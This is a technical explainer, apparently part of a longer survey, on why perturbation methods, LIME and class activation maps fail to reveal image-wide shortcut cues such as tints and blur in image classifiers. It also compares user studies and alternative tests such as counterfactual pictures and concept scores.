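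Separate color channels are a simpler remedy with a mixed record. They preserve the information that red matters, but in Clark and colleagues' experiment the lightness channel's score mostly followed the test picture. *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models* measures how the output changes when a chosen color covers a pixel. A negative score means that the color lowers the model's output for the class, so the pixel's original color probably mattered. A positive score means that a color missing from the picture would raise that output. In principle, such a map could show that a classifier called a skin photograph healthy because it lacked the warm tint, which ordinary heatmaps show poorly.

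## Why do perturbation and class activation maps miss the cue or settle on the object?

Perturbation methods miss an image-wide cue because hiding one patch of a picture leaves the cue in the rest of it. Class activation maps can register the cue, but the software that displays them usually subtracts whatever is the same everywhere and amplifies the remaining differences, which often follow the object.

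Direct measurements cover only part of this question. Zhou and colleagues tested LIME and Grad-CAM on planted cues that filled part of a photograph, and Clark and colleagues did not test perturbation methods or class activation maps in their lightness experiment. The explanation of how these methods treat a tint over a whole photograph therefore rests mostly on calculation, with some support from experiments on networks that had no planted cue.

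### Hiding one patch in fifty

Suppose a skin classifier measures only a photograph's average tint $m$, on a scale where neutral gray is 0, and computes the probability of disease as

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = 100\,(m - 0.05)$$

A photograph with a tint of 0.10 everywhere gets $z = 5$, or 99.3%. We then divide it into 50 equal patches and paint some of them gray.

| Gray patches | 0 | 1 | 10 | 25 | 40 | 50 |
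|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average tint | 0.10 | 0.098 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Probability of disease | 99.3% | 99.2% | 95.3% | 50.0% | 4.7% | 0.7% |

The classifier uses only the tint, yet graying any single patch lowers the predicted probability by only about 0.15 percentage points. The 50 single-patch scores add up to about 7 points, while graying the whole picture lowers the probability by almost 99. If each patch is scored by the change in $z$ instead, it gets 0.2, and the scores add up to the full change of 10, but they are still all equal, so the map is flat.

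The probability depends on how many patches are gray, not which ones. An inspector could notice this by plotting the probability against the number of gray patches, but a heatmap doesn't show it.

A real classifier would probably use the lesion too, and a perturbation map would then hide the tint much as a gradient map does. Suppose the lesion fills one patch and adds 2 to $z$. Graying that patch lowers $z$ by 2.2, and graying any other lowers it by 0.2. The lesion's patch is 11 times as bright as any other on the map, even though the tint contributes five times as much to $z$ in total as the lesion does. If the map shows changes in probability instead of $z$, the lesion's patch is about 36 times as bright.

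### What LIME's regression returns

LIME hides about half the patches in each copy of the picture, so it might seem better suited to a cue that is everywhere. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, derived the weights that its regression approaches as the number of copies grows. If all copies count equally, the weight of patch $j$ is

$$\beta_j = 2\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[f \mid \text{patch } j \text{ visible}] - \mathbb{E}[f]\bigr)$$

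where $f$ is the classifier's output. For the tint classifier with a gray fill, the output averages 50% over all copies and about 52.25% over the copies in which a given patch is visible. Every patch therefore gets a weight of 0.045. That is about 30 times the score from hiding one patch, because the copies fall on the steep middle part of the probability curve, but it is still the same for every patch.

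Ties matter because LIME usually highlights only the patches with the largest positive weights, typically five. With 1,000 copies, chance moves each weight by less than 0.001, but that is enough to decide which five of 50 equal patches rank highest. If a lesion covers 15 of the patches, at least one of five randomly chosen patches will fall on it 85% of the time. The example is close to ordinary practice, since the R version of LIME documented by tidymodels defaults to 50 superpixels, a gray fill and 1,000 copies. An inspector who repeated the analysis with new random copies would see different patches highlighted, which would at least be a warning.

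Real superpixels differ in size, and this usually matters more than chance does. For a linear model with a black fill, a superpixel's weight is the sum of coefficient times pixel value over its pixels. In a map of average tint, a superpixel covering 4% of the picture therefore gets twice the weight of an equally tinted one covering 2%. Because superpixels group similar pixels, their borders often follow the outlines of objects. A plain object on a cluttered background could easily be the largest superpixel, and LIME would then highlight it because of its size.

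LIME also gives redder patches larger weights, as Integrated Gradients does with a black baseline. Garreau and Mardaoui found in experiments that, for sufficiently smooth models, LIME's weights resemble Integrated Gradients scores summed over each superpixel.

A texture could be harder still for LIME. Garreau and Mardaoui also analyzed a detector that responds only if every pixel of a certain shape is bright. If the shape extends over $p$ patches that go dark when hidden, each patch gets a weight of about

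$$\frac{1}{2^{\,p-1}}$$

This is 1 for a shape inside one patch and 0.06 for a shape spread over five. For a pattern that must be visible in all 50 patches, it is about $2 \times 10^{-15}$, because random copies almost never leave all of it visible. The same formula applies to a detector that needs the texture in any one patch, because hiding a patch matters only if all the others are already hidden. A network that relied entirely on the texture in either way would get a blank map.

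### The fill can keep the cue or add it

Perturbation methods have to fill a hidden patch with something, and each choice of fill affects an image-wide cue differently. *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* lists constant values, a blurred copy, random noise and content from a generative model as common choices. For photographs, LIME usually defaults to the patch's own average color.

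| Fill | Average tint of the patch | Fine detail in the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral gray | Removes it | Removes it, but may add an edge at the border |
| The patch's own average color | Keeps it | Removes it |
| A blurred copy | Nearly keeps it | Reduces it |
| Random noise | Replaces it with the noise's average | Adds more |

With LIME's default fill, the tint classifier's output stays at 99.3% in every copy, so all the weights are exactly zero. Garreau and Mardaoui point out more generally that a patch can get a weight near zero if the fill resembles it, even when the patch is important.

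Zhou and colleagues used the default version of LIME on their bird photographs. The patches it hid would have kept much of the shifted hue or dimming but lost most of the watermark's lettering and the random pixels. This probably put LIME at a disadvantage with the color and brightness cues, but Zhou and colleagues didn't compare different fills.

A gray fill also causes problems when the cue is brightness. If a network uses darkness as evidence for an animal, graying a patch with a brightness of 0.1 raises it to 0.5 and weakens that evidence. Graying a patch already at 0.5 does nothing, and graying one at 0.8 darkens the picture and strengthens the evidence. The map would therefore highlight the darkest parts of the picture, such as a black dog, even if the network did not use the dog's shape.

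Any fill that creates an edge can also distort a sharpness detector's output. In the blurred row of six pixels from the gradient example (0, 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1, 1), the squared differences between neighbors sum to 1/3. The last two pixels are plain white and carry no information about blur, but blacking them out doubles the sum to 2/3 because it creates a new step next to them. A perturbation map would therefore give this plain area a high score.

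Fong and Vedaldi chose blurring as their default fill partly to avoid such sharp edges. Their method searches for the smallest region whose deletion lowers the score of a class. If a mask $M$ is 1 where the picture stays intact and 0 where the method deletes it, the search minimizes

$$\lambda\,\lVert 1 - M \rVert_1 + f_c(x_M)$$

where $x_M$ is the altered picture, $f_c$ the probability of the class, and $\lambda$ the price of deleting more. With a constant color as fill, one search left a pole in the picture and drew sharp, unnatural shapes in the sky instead, which confused the network just as well. Blur caused fewer such artifacts. It also helped the method find a real shortcut: for a photograph labeled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered the spoon and not the jar of sauce, and the training pictures for that class did appear to contain more spoons than jars.

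Blurring the part of a photograph that contains a spoon makes the spoon unrecognizable, but blurring a tinted patch hardly changes its average color. No deletion by blurring therefore lowers the tint classifier's output, and the optimal mask deletes nothing. The blur fill causes this failure, not the search for a mask. With a neutral gray fill and Fong and Vedaldi's default penalty on deleted area, the optimal mask for this classifier would delete about 98% of the photograph, which is close to the right answer.

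If a network has learned blur as a cue, "deleting" a region by blurring it strengthens the cue instead of removing it. For example, if a photograph already has a blur with a standard deviation of 8 pixels, adding a blur of 10 pixels gives the region a combined blur of $\sqrt{8^2 + 10^2} \approx 12.8$ pixels. The map therefore can't show that the blur was the reason for the network's answer.

### Why hiding things can't show a missing cue

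When the tint classifier gets a photograph without any tint, it outputs $z = -5$, which means a 99.3% probability that the skin is healthy. Graying one patch, or all 50, leaves the average tint at 0 and the output unchanged. Every patch therefore gets a score of zero, even though the missing tint is the only reason for the answer.

The calculation agrees with Zhou and colleagues' suggestion that a method like LIME can hide a watermark more easily than it can construct one. In principle, filling the patches with a warm color instead of gray could reveal a warm tint. Each altered patch would then raise $z$ by 0.2, and the map would show a small, equal effect everywhere. But only an inspector who already suspected a warm tint would choose that fill.

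With blur, the imbalance can be reversed. A blurred fill can blur a sharp photograph, but it can't sharpen a blurred one. The map might therefore show that a network relies on the absence of blur, but not that it relies on the presence of blur. Even then, the bright areas would be misleading, because blurring a plain wall changes almost nothing. The map would highlight detailed areas, which in many photographs belong to the object.

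### How a flat class activation map becomes a hot spot

Class activation maps don't hide anything, so they avoid the problem of the fill. After Grad-CAM has discarded the negative values, software stretches the 7 by 7 grid of a ResNet-34 over the photograph, so that each number covers roughly 32 by 32 pixels and blends into its neighbors. The software then commonly rescales the result to run from 0 to 1:

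$$L'_{ij} = \frac{L_{ij} - \min L}{\max L - \min L}$$

Suppose one feature map measures the tint and responds almost equally everywhere, with values from 0.98 to 1.02. The network treats these values as practically the same. Rescaling turns 0.98 into 0, 1.00 into 0.5 and 1.02 into 1. The 4% difference now appears as a hot spot at full contrast, and the inspector looks for its cause at that place in the photograph.

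Rescaling also discards the map's overall level. A photograph with almost no tint might have values from 0.00 to 0.04. If they vary in the same pattern as the strongly tinted photograph's values, the two displayed maps are identical. The original values are easy to tell apart, because in a network that averages its last feature maps, the average of the class activation map equals the class score apart from a constant. Dividing by the largest value without subtracting the smallest would preserve more of this information for the tinted photograph, whose map would run from 0.96 to 1, but the other photograph's map would still run from 0 to 1. Displaying all maps on one fixed scale would show the difference in level.

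The hot spot takes the object's shape if the object's features also carry some weight. Suppose the tint contributes 1.0 in all 49 cells and the object's features add 0.2 in the 10 cells the object covers. The tint then accounts for 96% of the average, but the rescaled map is 1 on the object and 0 everywhere else, exactly as it would be if the network ignored the tint and used only the object.

The response to the tint may be stronger on the object. In *Debiased-CAM to mitigate image perturbations with faithful visual explanations of machine learning*, Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim (2022) imitated a camera with the wrong white balance by multiplying the red, green and blue values of every pixel by fixed factors. If the factor for red is 1.1, a light pixel with a red value of 200 gains 20, while a dark pixel with a value of 20 gains only 2. A feature map that responds to the added red would be strongest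 on light areas. In a photo of a pale dog on a dark lawn, it would therefore highlight the dog even though it is responding to the tint.

A uniform tint can produce a central blob in the map. Many networks surround the picture and each feature map with zeros so that filters can work at the border. A filter that averages 3 by 3 cells of a uniform map with value 1 gives 1 in the interior, 2/3 along the edges and 4/9 in the corners. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, these values become 1, 0.4 and 0. Photographers tend to put their subject near the center, so the bright area would often cover it. A trained network has many layers and may compensate for this effect, so the example shows only that a central hot spot doesn't require a central cue.

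Class activation maps also have trouble when a cue is absent. A network can use a constant in its last layer to call skin "healthy" by default, and lower that score when it detects a tint. In an untinted photograph, the tint's feature map is zero and the class activation map omits the constant, so only small values from other features remain. Rescaling then makes those values look important.

These examples are idealized. The Grad-CAM map of a colored digit that Stammer and colleagues discussed can't test them, because only the digit was colored.

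### Highlights in areas the network cannot see

Grad-CAM has a further weakness in networks that don't average their last feature maps. It applies a single weight to each feature map at every position, although later layers may use the map in one part of the picture but not in another. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested the consequences by building a network that could not use the bottom of a picture.

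They began with a proof for a simple network that has one layer of filters followed by one linear layer. The weights are random, except that the linear layer ignores the lower half of the feature maps. With $V$ filters, the expected Grad-CAM score at any position $(i,j)$, including the ignored half, is at least

$$\frac{V-20}{\sqrt{V}}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\;\lVert p_{ij} \rVert_2$$

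Here $p_{ij}$ is the piece of the picture under the filter, $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the random weights, and $h \times w$ and $h' \times w'$ are the sizes of the feature maps before and after the network shrinks them. With more than 20 filters, the value is positive wherever the picture isn't black, and it grows with the brightness of the piece. So Grad-CAM tends to highlight whatever activates the filters, whether or not the network uses it.

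The proof covers only an untrained network, so Taimeskhanov and colleagues also trained a version of VGG16, a standard classifier, on ImageNet. Its last feature maps measured 14 by 14, and they permanently set to zero all the weights that connected the bottom nine rows to the next layer. The top five rows still receive some information from farther down the picture, so only the bottom 54 of its 224 pixel rows, or 24% of its area, were completely invisible to the network. The network still chose the right class 66.5% of the time, compared with 71.5% for the same design without the zeroed weights.

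The test used two sets of 100 pictures, each picture with one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the invisible strip. One set came from joining photographs and the other from an image generator. Each map's result is its size in the invisible strip divided by its total size, where size is the square root of the sum of squared scores. In the table, a correct map gets 0 and a completely flat one gets 49.

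| Method | Joined photographs | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Because the measure uses squared scores, Grad-CAM's 22.7 means that about 5% of the squared total fell in the strip, not that 23% of the score did. So Grad-CAM did concentrate on the part of the picture visible to the network, but it also assigned some of the score to the strip, which could not have affected the answer. Results varied a lot between pictures, with a standard deviation of 13.4 for the joined photographs.

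HiResCAM avoids the error by giving each position its own weight. But its maps were blank over the bottom 61% of the picture, when only 24% of the picture could not affect the network's output. Some of the blank area did affect the output, through the rows above it.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that an object can appear in a class activation map when the network has no access to it, though they planted no cue and so didn't test how Grad-CAM treats a tint. The error shouldn't arise in the same way in the ResNet-34 that Zhou and colleagues used, because that network averages its final feature maps and a single weight per map therefore loses nothing. In such a network, rescaling and the object's own features are more likely explanations for an object-shaped map of a tint.

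### How blur and color casts move the map

Zhang and colleagues measured how Grad-CAM maps shift when a whole picture changes. They applied the same kinds of change to all classes, so blur and color did not predict the label. Their study therefore shows how far a map can move without a planted shortcut.

| Task | Number of pictures | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing objects | 13,395 | Blur |
| Recognizing activities from a wearable camera | 44,902 | Blur, color temperature |
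| Writing captions | 123,287 | Blur |
| Describing outdoor scenes | 4,584 | Day to night |

They compared three networks for each task. The first was trained only on clean pictures, and the second was trained on altered pictures as well. The third, DebiasedCNN, was also trained to make its Grad-CAM map for an altered picture match the first network's map for the clean original. They measured the pixel-by-pixel correlation between those two maps.

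As the blur increased, the maps differed more from those for the sharp pictures. When a photograph of a person holding a fish was blurred by 16 pixels, the first network gave "fish" a probability of 39%, but its map highlighted the person, so the map's correlation with the one for the sharp photograph was −0.31. Ordinary training on blurred pictures improved predictions but helped the maps much less. On the wearable camera's pictures, it raised the correlation by less than 44%, while the extra goal raised it by up to 229%.

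Color shifts changed the maps less than blur did. A shift toward orange had more effect than one toward blue, which fits with its larger change in pixel values. Training on color-shifted pictures barely affected the network's performance but moved the maps further from the clean version. A tint can therefore alter a network's maps even when it gives no clue to the class, so a changed map doesn't prove that the network uses a shortcut.

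In pilot tests, adjusting brightness and contrast barely changed the maps. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because such adjustments preserve the order of pixel values. The result is reassuring for a network that ignores brightness, because its map should stay the same. But they didn't test a network that had learned brightness as a shortcut, and its map might stay on the object too.

Zhang and colleagues call a map "faithful" if it resembles the one for the clean picture, which differs from being faithful to what the network does with the picture it is given. They acknowledge that the distorted maps "truly reflect the model reasoning" of the ordinary networks. If blurring a photograph makes a network respond to the person, a map that highlights the fish is less accurate, although it is easier to accept.

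People preferred maps that resembled the clean picture's map. In one user study, 32 participants rated from 1 to 10 how well maps of blurred pictures represented the label. The clean picture's map averaged 7.8, DebiasedCNN's maps 6.0 to 7.2, and the ordinary network's maps 3.1 to 5.0. In their comments, participants favored maps that covered the object, matched its shape and avoided the background.

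In a second study, 155 participants had to identify what a blurred picture showed. With moderate blur, they chose the wrong label 18.2% of the time when shown the ordinary network's maps and 9.5% of the time when shown DebiasedCNN's. The experimenters had picked pictures that were easy to recognize when sharp and whose maps visibly went wrong under strong blur, so the benefit may be smaller for typical pictures.

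DebiasedCNN's maps are an improvement for someone who wants to recognize a blurred object, but they could be harmful for someone looking for a planted cue. If blur had been a shortcut, the extra training goal would have rewarded the network for producing the map of a sharp photograph, with the highlight on the object, while training on the labels would still have rewarded it for using the blur. Zhang and colleagues warn of a similar danger with social bias, where developers could retrain an unfair model's explanations to make it appear fair.

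## Can people find such cues from heatmaps, and how do other tests compare?

Judging by a handful of user studies, people don't reliably find an unknown cue from heatmaps, but none of the cues in those studies covered the whole picture. Changing the suspected property and running the classifier again is a more direct test, but an inspector has to think of the property first. Some other alternatives to heatmaps can help with that.

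### Judging a faulty model

Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine learning model before. Participants saw the classifier's predictions along with SmoothGrad heatmaps, concept scores, the most influential training pictures or no explanation. A concept score measures how strongly a network's output responds to an idea, such as floppy ears, that someone has defined with example pictures. Some classifiers were sound and others relied on a planted cue. The experimenters warned only one group about possible cues. The table gives the median ratings.

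| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Reliant model, no warning | Reliant model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that participants who weren't warned did not conclusively reject the models that relied on the planted cues, whichever explanation they saw, and that participants who were warned rejected those models only when they saw concept scores.

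Heatmaps may still have made people a little more cautious. Without a warning, people who saw heatmaps gave the reliant model a median rating one point below the sound model's, while people who saw no explanation gave the two models equal median ratings. With a warning, the gap was one point for both heatmaps and concept scores. Concept scores count as the success because their lower median was 2, which is a rejection, while a 3 is not.

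The paper doesn't name the cue in these dog pictures. It reports that concept scores worked for "visible" cues, which suggests the cue was the pasted tag or the stripes rather than the blurred background. So the study probably doesn't show how people cope with blur, and it certainly doesn't show how they cope with a tint over the whole picture.

Willingness to deploy a model is also a crude measure of whether someone has found a cue. *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) reports that people in its pilot studies called a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased. People can also reject a model for reasons unrelated to the cue.

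Adebayo (2022), in *Towards Effective Tools for Debugging Machine Learning Models*, describes a smaller study in which 54 people played quality testers at a start-up. They judged one sound dog-breed classifier and six faulty ones using gradient heatmaps, but relied mainly on whether the predicted breeds were right. Checking predictions is a poor way to detect shortcuts, because a model that uses one usually gives correct answers on pictures like those it was trained on.

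### Finding a color without a heatmap

These ratings don't show how well people would do with only a good selection of pictures and no explanation method. *Two4Two* (Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt, 2021) provides a test for this, using computer-generated "animals" made of eight blocks. The two species differ in the position of their limbs, and the experimenters can separately control the animal's color, rotation and block shape, and the background color.

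In their user study, 30 people looked at 150 pictures without heatmaps, arranged in five columns by the network's score from one species to the other. Most (83%) noticed that the network used limb position, but only 43% noticed that it used the animal's color and 47% that it used rotation. Between 83% and 90% correctly dismissed the irrelevant properties.

Sixt and colleagues then compared a smaller grid of 50 sorted pictures with two more elaborate kinds of explanation. The legs usually identified the species, but they were ambiguous in a narrow range of positions. Color helped in those cases because one species was more often red and the other more often blue. The network reached 96.7% accuracy.

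One of the two explanations was a counterfactual picture, which is an altered version of a picture that gets a different answer from the network. Sixt and colleagues used an invertible network, which can turn its internal features back into a picture. It computes features $\varphi(x)$ and then a score $f(x) = w^T\varphi(x) + b$. Moving the features along $w$ and running the network backward gives

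$$\tilde{x} = \varphi^{-1}\bigl(\varphi(x) + \alpha w\bigr), \qquad f(\tilde{x}) = f(x) + \alpha\, w^T w$$

Participants saw rows of such pictures, in which an animal gradually changed from one species into the other.

The other explanation used concepts that an algorithm had extracted from one of the network's layers. Participants saw five example pictures for each concept, with the matching regions highlighted, so the display was much like a heatmap.

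Sixt and colleagues recruited 240 people and kept 192 after removing those whose written answers were copied or showed that they had misunderstood the task. Each participant used one kind of explanation and marked each of five properties as relevant or irrelevant to the network. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Property | Sorted pictures | Counterfactual pictures | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
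| Legs | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Animal's color | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| Background color (irrelevant) | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Average | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

Counterfactual pictures were no better than the sorted grid on average, but they were better at revealing the color cue. They also caused more false alarms about the background. Measurements by a separate network confirmed that the background's color shifted slightly in the counterfactuals, by 0.045 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.440 for the animal's color. Of the 21 participants who mentioned this shift, 12 concluded that the background mattered.

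Participants did worse with the concepts than they would have by guessing. They complained that a highlighted animal could mean that its color, shape or rotation mattered. Heatmaps have the same problem with a tint. The result is only indirect evidence about ordinary heatmaps, which Sixt and colleagues did not test.

People's expectations also mattered. Many participants dismissed color because they had seen blue and red animals of both species, and most of them missed the cue. Others accepted that color could be an imperfect clue, as a real tint usually is, and this helped them.

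A sorted grid might work better for a tint over the whole photograph than for the color of a small animal, because one end of the grid would look warmer. But it would look warmer even if the classifier ignored the tint. In the example of the two clinics with 1,000 skin photographs each, 80% of the warm-tinted pictures and 10% of the others show disease. A perfect classifier that looked only at lesions would label 900 pictures "diseased", of which 800 (89%) would be warm, and 1,100 "healthy", of which 200 (18%) would be warm. The grid can therefore help an inspector notice a tint, but she needs another test to find out whether the classifier uses it.

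### Changing the property and rerunning the classifier

The obvious next step is to add the tint to photographs that lack it, remove it from those that have it, and count the changed answers. If $q(x_i)$ is the altered version of picture $x_i$ and $\hat{y}$ the classifier's answer, the rate of change is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\bigl[\hat{y}(q(x_i)) \neq \hat{y}(x_i)\bigr]$$

The spurious score is a version of this test that counts only label changes to the cue's class. The test requires running the classifier twice per picture, but no access to its internals. If none of 300 pictures changes its label, we can be about 95% confident that the true rate of label changes is below 1%.

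An inspector can easily add a tint to a photograph, and she can remove one without knowing its color. To remove it, she rescales the photograph's red, green and blue channels until their averages are equal, as many cameras do to correct white balance. This also removes useful information about the disease if it reddens the skin all over, so she would have to consider that before concluding that the camera is the cause.

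Changed answers can be a misleading count. Sixt and colleagues altered one property of their animals at a time, with these effects on the network:

| Property | Changed answers | Median change in score | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs | 41.7% | 2.49 | 0.933 |
| Animal's color | 7.1% | 0.89 | 0.751 |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.58 | 0.307 |
| Background color | 2.6% | 0.52 | 0.006 |

The last column measures how much of the change in score is linear in the property. Background color changed almost as many answers as block shape did, but in no consistent direction. A learned shortcut should shift answers toward a particular class, so the direction of the changes helps distinguish a shortcut from general fragility.

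Counting changed answers can also miss a cue. The earlier classifier that scores a photograph by its average tint $m$, as $z = 100(m - 0.05)$, gives an untinted photograph a score of −5. Adding a tint of 0.02 raises the score to −3, which is still "healthy", so no answers change even though the classifier uses only the tint. A tint of 0.10 changes all of them. Trying several strengths and recording the scores as well as the labels helps avoid this problem.

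*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) describes an audit of classifiers for effusion, a buildup of fluid, in which the planted cue was the view from which the X-ray was taken. A simple filter can change a picture's tint but not its view, so the researchers used an image generator to change the view in every test picture. They trained classifiers at ten levels of correlation between view and effusion, from 0.50 to 0.95, and compared each classifier's answers on original, altered and control pictures. This paired comparison revealed shortcuts that did not show up in measures of accuracy.

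The researchers also trained classifiers on generated pictures with altered views, which made them less reliant on the view without making them worse at detecting effusion. They used a different generator for the audit, because a classifier could otherwise have passed by fitting the quirks of the generator used in training.

### Suppressing one kind of feature at a time

People can test whether a network depends on color without suspecting a particular tint. Burgert and colleagues suppress one kind of feature in every test picture and measure the share of the original accuracy that remains. They remove color by converting pictures to grayscale, and reduce texture with a smoothing filter that mostly preserves edges. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into a grid of patches and shuffle them. A 3 by 3 grid disrupts the overall outline, and a 6 by 6 grid also breaks up smaller parts.

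The test used 800 pictures from 16 everyday categories, with 20 people and a range of networks pretrained on ImageNet or similar collections. The people saw each picture for a fifth of a second.

| | 3 by 3 shuffle | 6 by 6 shuffle | Smoothing | Grayscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
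| CLIP, trained on pictures with text | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude from the drop under the 6 by 6 shuffle that these networks rely mainly on local shape, though better training makes this reliance much weaker. They also object to the pictures that suggested a bias toward texture, such as the cat with an elephant's skin, because the borrowed texture brought color and bits of outline with it and covered the background as well as the object. A network that adds up evidence from all over the picture would therefore get more evidence for the elephant than for the cat. A planted texture or tint has the same advantage, so a network's strong response to one doesn't show that it prefers such cues in ordinary photographs.

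The comparison by Burgert and colleagues is uneven because shuffling removes more of the shape than smoothing removes of the texture. In their measurements, smoothing with nearly the same settings left 52% of the texture in a picture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape. This may explain part of the difference between 79.5% and 27.6%. They acknowledge that their methods reduce features without eliminating them, and that shuffling adds artificial borders between patches. The evidence against a texture bias is reasonable, but the table doesn't measure exactly how much more shape matters.

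Converting medical images to grayscale substantially reduced accuracy on most of the datasets tested. The exception was a set of chest X-rays, which had no color to begin with.

If a classifier used only the tint of the skin photographs, shuffling the patches would leave its accuracy at 85%, because shuffling doesn't change the average color. In grayscale, every photograph would look untinted, so the classifier would call all 2,000 of them healthy and its accuracy would fall to 55%. A classifier that used the lesion's shape would show roughly the opposite pattern. But one that used the lesion's color would also lose accuracy in grayscale, and color is a legitimate sign of many skin diseases.

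Each transformation also fails to remove some image-wide cues. Grayscale, for example, keeps differences in brightness, so removing those takes a separate step that gives all pictures the same brightness. If a network has learned blur as a cue, smoothing may add that cue to every picture. The test pictures also have to contain the cue, since suppressing a tint has no effect on pictures without one.

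### Concept scores and influential training pictures

Concept scores were the most successful explanation in Adebayo and colleagues' user study, but they failed on blur. To compute one, an inspector trains a simple linear classifier to separate pictures with and without the concept by the network's activations $h$ at some layer. Its weights give a direction $\theta$, the concept vector, and the network's sensitivity to the concept for class $k$ is

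$$S_k(x) = \nabla_h f_k(h(x)) \cdot \theta$$

A positive value means that a small step toward the concept raises the score for the class. The usual concept score, TCAV, is the share of the class's pictures with a positive value.

Adebayo and colleagues used concepts such as the wrist and the finger joints for their hand X-rays, with 325 pictures for each, and added the planted cues as further concepts. They repeated the linear training 100 times and compared the results with a statistical test. When they included the right cue as a concept, the test detected reliance on the tag and the stripes but not on the blurred background. When they left out the cue and used only wrists and joints, the test detected none of the three. Concept scores caused fewer false alarms than heatmaps.

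A failed significance test doesn't prove that the network's activations contain no trace of blur. The direction of a concept vector can also depend on how one computes it. In Dreyer and colleagues' brightened X-rays, one method produced a vector that matched the true change in activations far better than the others did.

A related method, ACE, is designed to find concepts automatically by cutting pictures into segments and grouping similar ones. Adebayo and colleagues found that the segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples they tested and was ineffective for stripes and blur. ACE also seems unsuited to tints, since a tint has no segment of its own.

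Ranking the training pictures shows the inspector whole pictures, which might suit a tint better. The method estimates how much the error $\ell$ on a test picture $x_t$ would change if a training picture $x_i$ had more weight:

$$I(x_t, x_i) = -\nabla_\theta \ell(x_t)^T H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(x_i)$$

$\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $H$ for the second derivatives of the training error. These estimates can be unreliable for deep networks, so Adebayo and colleagues computed them on a simpler linear model that imitated the network. For test pictures with a planted cue, the top-ranked training pictures contained the cue more often if the network relied on that cue. This held for all three cues, including blur, which concept scores had missed.

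They warn that an inspector has to start from a test picture that contains the cue. This is a serious obstacle for a rare artifact, but less so for a common one. If half of all photographs have a warm tint, five random ones will include at least one warm photograph 97% of the time. Interpreting the result is harder. In the clinics' data, 89% of the diseased skin is in warm photographs, so the influential diseased examples would look mostly warm even if the classifier used only lesions. Participants in the user study gave every model a median of 3 with this method, so they evidently had trouble drawing conclusions from it.

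Cardozo and colleagues also tried influential training pictures and concept extraction. In their test, a trained classifier rather than a person picks out the networks that rely on a cue. The table shows the classifier's accuracy with these methods and with heatmaps on their flat computer-generated shapes.

| Cue | Heatmaps | Training pictures | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 79.9% | 88.7% | 71.5% |
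| Stripe | 83.1% | 88.1% | 70.7% |
| Noise in every pixel | 71.7% | 79.5% | 74.4% |

Training pictures were the most informative for every cue. Concepts were more informative than heatmaps only for noise. This fits the idea that an image-wide cue is easier to describe as a property than as a location, but the margin was small.

### Pictures that show the change

A counterfactual picture can show a tint as a tint. Suppose a classifier's output is $F(x) = g^T x$, and we look for the smallest change to the pixels that raises it by $d$. The answer is

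$$\tilde{x} = x + \frac{d}{\lVert g \rVert^2}\, g$$

The two models had identical heatmaps after the usual processing, but their counterfactuals look different. For the model that averages the red values of four pixels, raising the output by 0.1 means adding 0.1 to all four, so the picture becomes redder. For the model that measures contrast, a small step makes the red pixels redder and the others less red.

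The advantage shrinks when a classifier also uses a small feature. In the earlier example, where the classifier used the redness of both the whole photograph and a small lesion, the gradient was 21 times as large inside the lesion as outside it. The smallest change would therefore redden the lesion 21 times as much as the rest of the skin, where the tint would be just as hard to see as in a heatmap. An image generator might avoid this if it represents a change of lighting as one change instead of thousands of small ones.

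Medical researchers have begun to use such generators. *Conditional Diffusion Models are Medical Image Classifiers* (2025) describes a classifier that is itself an image generator. It reconstructs a picture under each possible diagnosis and chooses the diagnosis with the smallest error. In one example, the healthy version it generated of a melanoma image had a different color and intensity. A heatmap could only have marked the area. The example can't show whether the model had learned a shortcut, since melanomas do differ from healthy skin in color. The method also explains only classifiers of this kind, so it doesn't help someone inspecting an ordinary network.

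*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) warns that when a separate generator alters a picture, a change may reflect the classifier, what the generator learned about typical pictures, or an accident of the search. Its method uses no generator and builds the altered picture from regions that the classifier's own explanations identify as causes. The goal is a picture close to the original that the classifier assigns to the other class, whether or not it looks realistic. This removes one source of confusion, but it isn't clear that a method built on such explanations would reveal an image-wide cue.

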